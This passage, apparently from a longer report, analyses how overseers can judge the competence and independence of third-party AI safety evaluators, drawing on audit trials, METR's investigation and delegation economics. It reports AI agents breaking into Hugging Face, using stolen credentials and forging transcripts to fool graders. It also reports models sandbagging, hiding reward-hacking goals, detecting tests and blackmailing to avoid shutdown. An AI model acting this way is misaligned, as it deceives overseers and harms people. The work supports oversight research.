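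AI evaluators may agree because they use the same tools. Petri, an open-source program that holds test conversations with a model, comes with ready-made scenarios. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that these cover a fairly narrow range, mostly opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Two evaluators that rely on them will tend to miss the same problems.

Evaluators may also share a limited view of the developer. In November 2026 OpenAI announced assessments by four organisations with different methods, including Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Agreement among them would be stronger evidence than agreement among four organisations running the same test. But according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, OpenAI can in many cases choose which staff the assessors speak to, so all four could miss something OpenAI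 didn't show them.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and beliefs those experts consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field that awards it, and AI evaluation is a young field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes third-party assessment of the most advanced models as "relatively nascent". An overseer can look at where an evaluator's staff trained, but Goldman's argument for doing so depends on somebody having already verified the competence of the people who trained them.

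An overseer can often discover an evaluator's interests more easily than its ability. A financial tie to the developer is a reason to discount an evaluator's clearance, but an evaluator with no such tie can still be bad at finding faults.

### Track records

Goldman thinks past performance may be the best evidence of an expert's competence, and that laypeople can judge it by comparing old predictions with what happened. For example, few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when a question has thousands of possible answers, such as which medicine will cure a patient.

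Verdicts on AI models rarely become checkable in this way. Suppose, as before, that one model in ten is unsafe and one unsafe model in ten causes a disaster after release. An evaluator that cleared every model without looking would have a 61% chance of seeing no disaster after 50 releases. The evaluator in the running example would have an 87% chance of seeing none after 50 clearances. The careful evaluator is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely as the careless one to have a record without a disaster.

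Overseers can score forecasts about more ordinary events instead. An evaluator might give the probability that outsiders will bypass a safeguard within 30 days of release, or that the developer's next model will pass a particular test. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% then scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower averages are better, and someone who always says 50% will average 0.25. A good score shows that the evaluator understands how models usually behave, but rare disasters may have different causes.

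An overseer can also check some of the smaller claims behind a verdict. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To find out how much of the agents' activity its records covered, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the records for the action that had produced each one. It also estimated when agents had acted, and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's staff could repeat either check far more easily than the whole investigation. An evaluator that gets such details wrong deserves less trust on the larger question, although getting them right doesn't prove its conclusion.

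A third option is replication, in which another team, or the same team without access to its earlier results, repeats part of the work. This can reveal how much of a finding was luck. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator examine one model 16 times for a hidden fault, using only ordinary conversation, and it identified the fault once. An overseer who received one of the other 15 reports would have thought the model had no such fault. Repeating the work with the same method won't reveal a mistake in that method.

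### Planted faults

The strongest available check is to give an evaluator models whose faults somebody else already knows. Reasoning Lab's *Experts and Expertise* quotes a medical editor whose journal tested peer reviewers in a similar way, by inserting eight errors into a paper and sending it out for review. A few reviewers commented on four or five errors, more found one or two, and "quite a lot" found none.

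Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran such a test in 2025. They trained an AI model to pursue a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, four teams that did not know the objective searched the model with auditing tools, and three found it. That is encouraging, but all four teams examined the same model, so the result doesn't establish what share of faulty models they would catch. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate either, because the exercise included no harmless models designed to provoke false alarms.

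*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in its test of whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless ones with odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It classified only one model correctly, accusing all three harmless models and missing one sandbagger. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

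The models' makers were trying to fool the investigators, so the exercise resembles an audit of a dishonest developer more than a routine one. Taylor and colleagues also say that one team and ten models, including those from an easier practice round, are too few to estimate error rates. The result is still a warning to overseers who worry only about missed dangers, because these investigators' accusations were no more reliable than their clearances. The rules also required the evidence behind each accusation to be reasonably easy for a referee to follow, and overseers could require the same.

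AuditBench, released in 2026, replaced the human investigators with an AI system so that researchers could repeat the test many times. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess. The AI investigator, based on one of Anthropic's smaller models, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts through ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many varied prompts.

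Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3% across tools on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. In the running example, the leaders should stop relying on clearances if the detection rate falls below 28%, so the same investigator could be good enough for one kind of fault and too weak for another. These figures may overstate the investigator's competence, because an evaluator with ten guesses per model would also accuse many harmless models of something. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during normal training. A more capable investigator might do better, though.

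An overseer could commission a test like this for its own evaluator. The models should be new, since an evaluator could practise on the published ones, and some should be harmless. The evaluator shouldn't know which jobs are tests, or it may work harder on them. Somebody other than the developer should choose the faults, because a developer could plant easy ones to make a friendly evaluator look good or nearly undetectable ones to discredit a critic. Even ten faulty models would be informative. If the evaluator caught eight, the overseer could rule out a detection rate below about 49% at the 5% significance level, at least for faults of that kind.

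### Models that recognise tests

An overseer that tests an evaluator with planted faults won't learn whether the evaluator can catch a model that behaves well because it recognises the test, unless some of the planted models do this too. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that test awareness rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained through reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. During tests, models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it. These 2025 figures may understate the problem in newer models.

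Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works, argues that evaluators need deeper access in response, including access to a model's internal workings. The evidence that this access helps is mixed. On AuditBench's easiest models, tools that read or altered internal activity raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had received the tougher training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by nearly four percentage points. These results suggest that an overseer shouldn't assume an evaluator with complete access is competent. They don't refute Apollo Research's argument, because those models hide a behaviour when questioned about it rather than recognise a test.

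### The Hugging Face investigation

Even a capable evaluator can produce unreliable work if it has too little time. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident, including its root causes, could take weeks or months. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven narrower questions. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

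They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Three people couldn't read that much in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR said these agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that their output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

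The investigators checked samples of the analysis, but it ran to well over a thousand pages, and they wrote that they had to defer substantially to the agents that produced it. This put them in the position of an overseer that can't verify its evaluator. They also had a reason to be suspicious, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, was also running about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed. It also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, the model failed to make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious.

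The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. Some of the attacking agents had found a way to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another, in order to fool the automated program they believed would grade them. About 7% of the transcripts contained such forgeries. All those METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

METR's claims therefore deserve different amounts of trust. Its finding that it had records for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages comes from a sample that OpenAI could check. Its accounts of why particular agents acted as they did depend more on summaries by unreliable AI agents, and METR warns that these may be too charitable. METR's candour about its errors helps an overseer see which findings to question, but the overseer still needs a measured detection rate.

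### Questions to put to an evaluator

- How many models with planted faults have you examined without knowing which were faulty, how many did you catch, and how many harmless ones did you accuse?
- Who chose those faults, and could any of the models recognise a test?
- Which claims in your report could our own staff check before the decision is due?
- Which of your forecasts from the past year turned out to be wrong?
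- How much of the evidence did a person read, and how did you check the work that you gave to AI systems?
- What would you have done with another month, or with access you didn't get?
- If another evaluator agrees with you, which of your mistakes could it have caught?

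## Judging an evaluator's independence

An evaluator may be skilled enough to find a fault and still have reasons to keep quiet about it. If the developer chooses the evaluator, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, the evaluator could lose its next contract by objecting. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from a randomised trial of factory pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

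### The Gujarat trial

From 1996, the High Court of Gujarat required the most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler gases, and reported to the regulator. Under rules meant to prevent cheating, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

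The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years from 2009. At about half of them, picked at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's measurements.
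- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants carried on as before. Near the end, the colleges repeated some measurements there too, so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of plants were just under the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, with readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit, where the auditors had reported 7%. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' measurements. The four changes cut that gap by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants with the new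 rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

These figures also give a rough detection rate. The colleges found 44.3% of readings at the ordinary plants over the limit, and the auditors reported 15.5%. The auditors therefore caught at most 35% of the violations, and fewer if some of those they reported weren't real. Under the new rules, they reported about 86% as many violations as the colleges found.

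Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extreme readings at ordinary plants account for part of the effect. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

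We can't tell from the trial which of the four changes produced the result, because the treated plants got all of them together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes probably also depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditor, they will look for a lenient one even when the fee is flat. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can bribe the auditor it has been assigned. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began, which may have been an effect of the pay, but the researchers had no randomised comparison for that. An AI developer that only moved its evaluators' fees into a neutral fund therefore couldn't count on a similar result.

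Repeat measurements are also much easier for waste water than for AI models. The nearest equivalent for models is probably the planted fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper, Rahman (2012), which recommends a contract in which the principal secretly changes something at random and checks whether the agent reports it. An overseer could base part of evaluators' pay on how well they do on planted models, including harmless ones.

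### What capture costs

An evaluator is captured if it serves the interests of the party it examines. Suppose capture halves the detection rate in the running example to 40% and leaves the false-alarm rate at 20%. Out of 1,000 models, the evaluator now clears 60 unsafe ones instead of 20. Leaders who follow its verdicts lose 7.8 units per model, so their gain over always withholding falls from 5.2 units to 1.2. A model it clears still has a 7.7% chance of being unsafe, just below the 9.1% threshold. More optimistic leaders, who initially put the chance that a model is unsafe at 5%, gain only 0.1 units from the captured evaluator, down from 2.1.

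Capture will often make false alarms rarer too. Suppose the evaluator suppresses half of the objections it would have made, whether or not the model is harmless. It then objects to 40% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, so an objection has the same likelihood ratio as before, 4, while a clearance still leaves a 6.9% chance of danger. If it suppresses its weakest objections first, the objections it still makes are stronger evidence than an independent evaluator's. So leaders who discover that an evaluator depends on the developer should discount its clearances, but that dependence gives them no reason to discount its objections.

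A developer that pressures its evaluator also makes the advice its own leaders receive less reliable. That matters less to leaders who mainly want a certificate to show regulators and the public.

### Who pays AI evaluators

METR has fewer financial ties to developers than most contractors would. According to Scripps News, it is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months. Developers do give it free model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its donations could probably cover much of this usage, but METR can't buy access to an unreleased model from a developer that has stopped cooperating.

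An evaluator's dependence on developers has limits. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that METR did without company involvement. But when METR has partnered with developers, they have had some say over what it published. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final wording.

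Accenture is in a different position because Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluations, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture therefore stands to gain when companies adopt the models it is evaluating. The evaluation deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. That would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but no less dependent on developers as a group.

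Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the test. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could presumably survive losing Anthropic's fees. On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter with a stricter test. They wanted evaluators that frontier AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no reward contingent on their findings. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the second condition.

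The stricter test seems better because the people who manage a client's account may badly want to keep it even if their firm could survive without that client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

Even the letter's test allows the developer to pay a flat fee, and an evaluator's future income can still depend on its findings if the developer decides who gets the next contract. Anthropic has said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Koivula and Tlaie describe a precedent for pooling. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An inspector that also insures the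 boilers loses money if it passes a bad one that later fails, which is a better incentive than a flat fee. This arrangement would be harder to set up for AI, where the worst losses might be too large for anyone to insure.

### Who chooses them

A developer that can pick its evaluator can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose it hires three evaluators, each as good as the one in the running example and all independent of each other, and publishes only a favourable verdict. An unsafe model will get at least one clearance 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Someone who sees the clearance but doesn't know about the other two evaluators will put the chance of danger at 2.7%, when it is 5.2%. The public can guard against this by asking the developer for a list of every evaluator it engaged, including any that never published.

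According to Mother Jones, OpenAI chooses which organisations assess it and in many cases also approves each member of their research teams. A developer has good reason to vet people who will handle unreleased models and trade secrets, but it could also use that power to keep out the researcher most likely to find problems. An overseer could ask the evaluator how many of its proposed staff the developer turned down, and why.

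The prospect of future rewards is harder to police than fees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is fairly good evidence of independence. Still, OpenAI may consider a purchase again, and the open letter's condition about ownership wouldn't apply until a sale went through. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's work closely resembles contract work, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety.

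Individual evaluators face similar temptations. Koivula and Tlaie warn that evaluators may later take jobs at companies they have evaluated, and that those who came from AI companies may hold shares they can't yet sell. The usual remedy for job moves is a cooling-off period, during which evaluators may not join a company they have examined. A similar rule could stop former employees from evaluating a company while they still hold its shares.

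Banning former AI company employees altogether would exclude needed expertise in such a small field. METR's staff includes people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their experience is part of what makes METR competent. It would be more sensible to publish these ties and keep each person off evaluations of their former employer for a few years. METR already separates some of its staff for a related reason. According to Clubic, its team inside Anthropic doesn't share its work even with METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

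### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, who know where the problems are likely to be. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The violations included work involving an outside evaluator.

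Tomek Korbak, one of the three AI safety researchers OpenAI fired, had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Mikita Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property.

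Balesni, Korbak and the third researcher, Jasmine Wang, then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reported that the three also denied being the source of a press article about security concerns at OpenAI.

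OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October, and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and promised to keep working with outside assessors. They didn't describe the breach, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

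Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, criticizes OpenAI but accepts that it could have had good reasons that are hard to publish. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. In November, however, OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors, with less access than METR had proposed.

The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with an evaluator, but not what they did wrong, will probably say less to the next evaluator. The detection rate could then fall without anyone pressuring the evaluator. The letter urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and Mowshowitz calls those rules a key early test. An overseer could ask to see the rules before relying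 on a clearance.

### The opposite worry

Some critics think AI evaluators are biased towards alarm. An organisation founded to look for catastrophic risks may attract staff and donors who expect to find them, and a frightening result gets more attention than a reassuring one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. El Destape reports that some of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long been concerned about AI.

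The table compares the original evaluator with a captured one and with an alarmist one that objects to 90% of unsafe models and 60% of safe ones.

| Evaluator | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of danger after an objection | Chance of danger after a clearance | Gain from following verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% | 30.8% | 2.7% | 5.2 |
| Captured | 40% | 20% | 18.2% | 7.7% | 1.2 |
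| Alarmist | 90% | 60% | 14.3% | 2.7% | 2.6 |

The alarmist's clearances are as reassuring as the original evaluator's. Its objections are weak evidence, but these leaders should still follow them unless independent evidence favours safety by more than about 1.7 to 1. The threshold for overriding the original evaluator's objections is 4.4 to 1. Suspecting an evaluator of alarmism therefore isn't enough reason to ignore it, at least when a wrong release is ten times as bad as a wrong delay.

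There is some evidence of exaggeration in the field. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, criticised tests for scheming because many relied on anecdotes, lacked controls and were open to exaggerated interpretation. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the dispute that followed, in which Sacks claimed the methods were effectively designed to grab headlines.

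The best-known example came from a developer, Anthropic, whose researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who was planning to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, defended this as a way to educate people about the risks. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out what models are capable of. But all the models in the experiment tried to avoid the shutdown. If safe and unsafe models produce a result equally often, its likelihood ratio is 1, and an overseer would learn very little from it about any particular model.

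METR's record doesn't fit the charge of alarmism very well. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the methodology of a risk report while affirming that the risk was low. When METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, it warned that the estimate might be too high because the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. That conclusion is evidence against the suspicion that METR goes easy on Anthropic, but an alarmist evaluator might have reached it too.

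To distinguish the two biases, an overseer has to look at which way an evaluator's mistakes go. Given planted models, a captured evaluator will miss faults and an alarmist one will report faults in harmless ones. A captured evaluator's results may also bunch just under the threshold for action, as the Gujarat readings did. In its reports, a captured evaluator may put a serious finding in an appendix but leave it out of the summary, while an alarmist one may write a summary that claims much more than the experiments support.

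An evaluator's forecasts can be revealing too. Suppose it gives a 30% chance to each of 20 unrelated bad events and only one of them happens. If the forecasts were sound, the chance of one or fewer happening would be less than 1%.

An overseer can also compare verdicts on the same model from evaluators paid by different parties. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared credit ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with ratings from one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. If an evaluator paid by the developer is consistently more lenient than one paid by donors, either could be biased. But if the gap grows with the size of the developer's contract, it is more likely that the developer's money is biasing the evaluator it pays.

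## Settling in advance who has the last word

An overseer that knows which way its evaluator leans can try to correct for it. If the evaluator always asks for slightly tighter restrictions than the overseer wants, the overseer can loosen them a little. But an evaluator that expects this will ask for even tighter restrictions, the overseer will loosen those by more, and eventually the requests will contain little information. Economists' models of delegation show that an overseer can often do better if, before the evaluator reports, it gives up some of its power to correct the evaluator.

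This is compatible with Neth's point that a decider who hears an answer and then chooses freely never does worse, in expectation, than one who must obey it. Neth treats the answer as fixed, but an evaluator with interests of its own may answer differently depending on who will decide.

### Advice, delegation and limits

Suppose an overseer must decide how tightly to restrict a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (unrestricted release) to 1 (no release). The right level is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the evaluator knows it. The overseer's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the right one, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1. The evaluator is more cautious and always wants a level higher than the right one by b, its bias. This is the standard model in the economics of delegation, although economists usually describe a head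 office and a manager who wants too large a budget.

If the overseer decides alone, its best choice is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If it lets the evaluator decide, every decision is too strict by b and the loss is b². With a bias of 0.1, the loss is only 0.010.

The overseer does worse by asking this evaluator for advice and then deciding than by letting the evaluator decide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased expert will in effect report only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1 there are two intervals, below and above 0.3, and the overseer chooses the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right level is exactly 0.3, the evaluator would like 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. It prefers the lower midpoint when the right level is below 0.3 and the higher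 one when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. The average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

The evaluator can't credibly say anything more precise. It has reason to be honest only if each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4 here, and three such intervals don't fit on a scale of length 1. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the general formula: advice with j intervals leaves a loss of 1/(12j²) + (j² − 1)b²/3, and it is possible only if b is below 1/(2j(j − 1)). Even two intervals require a bias below 0.25. With a bias of 0.3, the overseer learns nothing from the evaluator's advice and loses 0.083, the same as if it had never asked. Letting this evaluator decide would be slightly worse, with a loss of 0.090.

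The overseer can also let the evaluator decide within limits. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) recounts the economist Bengt Holmström's 1977 proof that the best limits in this model form a single interval. For a bias of 0.1, the evaluator may choose any level up to a cap of 0.9. It gets the level it wants whenever the right level is below 0.8, and otherwise it chooses 0.9. If the overseer knew only that the right level was above 0.8, it would also choose 0.9, the average of the levels between 0.8 and 1. The loss falls to about 0.0087. With a bias of 0.3, the cap is 0.7 and the loss is 0.054, well below the loss from either full delegation or the overseer deciding alone.

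| Arrangement | Loss if b = 0.1 | Loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Evaluator advises | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Evaluator advises through a neutral mediator | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| Evaluator decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Evaluator decides, up to a cap | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

A mediator hears the evaluator privately and recommends a level to the overseer, who remains free to ignore it. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) found that the mediator should filter the evaluator's information and add noise to it. Mediation hardly helps if the evaluator's bias is small, but it allows some communication when the evaluator could not credibly tell the overseer anything directly. If both sides bind themselves to a third party's recommendation, the result can be as good as capped delegation.

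Under the cap, a cautious evaluator can restrict a model heavily but can't block it. An evaluator that is too lenient, perhaps because the developer pays it, needs the opposite limit, a minimum level of restriction. These limits depend on the squared loss, which counts a decision that is too strict and one that is too loose by the same amount as equally bad. If a loose decision could cause a catastrophe, the overseer has less reason to cap a cautious evaluator.

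In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) showed that a single interval is also the best limit in some more general models if the two parties' preferences are similar enough. Ball and Gao add that a more biased expert should get a lower cap.

The overseer may have no idea which levels of restriction are likely to be right. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) suppose that such an overseer judges each rule by its worst case. They find that, among rules without randomness, full delegation is best for any bias up to 0.5, and beyond that the overseer should fix the level itself. With a bias of 0.3, the worst-case loss is 0.090 if the evaluator decides and 0.25 if the overseer does, which reverses the ranking by average loss. The cap at 0.7 has the same worst case as full delegation.

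He and colleagues show that randomising the limits can lower the worst-case loss further. With a bias of 0.5, the overseer could fix the level at 0.25 a third of the time and otherwise let the evaluator choose anything from 0.5 to 1, which would cut the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.1875. However, a board seems unlikely to set an evaluator's powers by lottery.

### When advice is good enough

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that an overseer should prefer delegation to advice as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the overseer's uncertainty. In the standard model, delegation is better whenever the bias, b, is small enough for advice to be informative. Delegation has an expected loss of b². Advice with two intervals has an expected loss of b² + 1/48, and with more intervals the b² term is multiplied by at least 8/3. Delegation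 remains better than advice up to a bias of about 0.289, where b² reaches 1/12.

Dessein's result is surprising, since most people would expect an overseer to gain by keeping the final decision, but it relies on strong assumptions. In the standard model, the evaluator knows the right answer exactly, both sides know the size of the bias, and the overseer can't check anything the evaluator says. The overseer must also be able to give up the decision credibly. If the evaluator expects the overseer to take the decision back whenever it dislikes the evaluator's answer, the evaluator is only giving advice, even if its contract gives it the final decision.

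Whether to delegate also depends on what the overseer already knows. If it knows that the right level lies within a range of width 0.3, choosing the middle gives a loss of only 0.0075, less than the 0.010 from delegating to an evaluator with a bias of 0.1. A developer's leaders may know this much about ordinary product faults but not about whether their model recognises tests. They could therefore sensibly delegate the question of test recognition and keep the question of product faults.

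Changing how the overseer gets its advice can also reverse the result. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering of the junior's information makes honesty easier, and for some levels of conflict the minister does better by keeping the decision. *Informational control and organizational design* finds that communication can also beat delegation if the overseer limits how precise the expert's information is. Neither remedy is very attractive for AI evaluation, where a lack of information is already a serious problem.

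The choice between advice and delegation matters less when the decision is yes or no. On a continuous scale, the overseer always wants to adjust the evaluator's choice a little, which makes advice uninformative. Leaders who hear only "do not release" have nothing to adjust. Suppose the evaluator objects whenever it thinks a model has more than a 5% chance of being unsafe, while the leaders' own threshold is 9.1%. The leaders would like to release the models that fall between the two thresholds, but they can't tell which ones do. If models that draw an objection have, on average, a 30% chance of being unsafe, the leaders should follow every objection, and the outcome is the same as if the evaluator made the decision.

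*Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) makes the same contrast between discrete and continuous choices, but adds that asking an expert for advice carries a danger that delegating the decision avoids. An expert who expects the overseer to ignore its recommendation has no reason to gather information, and an overseer who expects an uninformed recommendation has no reason to listen. Neither can fix this by changing its own behaviour alone. A laboratory could end up in this situation with an evaluator it hired mainly to satisfy a regulator.

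### Formal and real authority

An overseer may have the right to make a decision without controlling it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, an overseer and an expert each try to find out which of several projects are good. An overseer that learns nothing approves whatever the expert proposes, because choosing a project at random could be much worse. The expert then has real authority without formal authority. Overload and urgency make this more common. For instance, outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to accept the thesis.

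AI developers don't fit this model perfectly. In the model, an overseer that has learned nothing can't pick out a good project without the expert's help. A developer that has learned nothing for itself still has an obvious alternative to following an adverse verdict, which is to release its AI system. Leaders who initially put the chance of danger at 2% will release it despite the verdict, so they have real authority even though they can't check the evaluator's work. Leaders who start at 10% and have no evidence of their own will follow every verdict, so their authority is only formal.

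An expert may also work less if the overseer keeps the right to overrule it. The expert weighs the effort against the chance that its findings will determine the outcome, and that chance is smaller if the overseer may overrule them.

To see how large the effect might be, suppose the overseer has a 50% chance of working out the best option on its own. If the expert's preferred option prevails, the overseer gets 90% of its greatest possible benefit. If the overseer's preferred option prevails, the expert gets half of its own greatest possible benefit. Suppose the expert would find its preferred option 80% of the time if the overseer never learned anything, and that this chance falls proportionally as the expert has less to gain from finding it. The expert will then succeed 40% of the time if the overseer can overrule it and 60% if it can't. On average, the overseer gets 68% of its greatest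 possible benefit by keeping formal authority and 74% by giving it up. An overseer with a 90% chance of finding the answer itself would do slightly better by keeping authority (90.7% against 90.0%).

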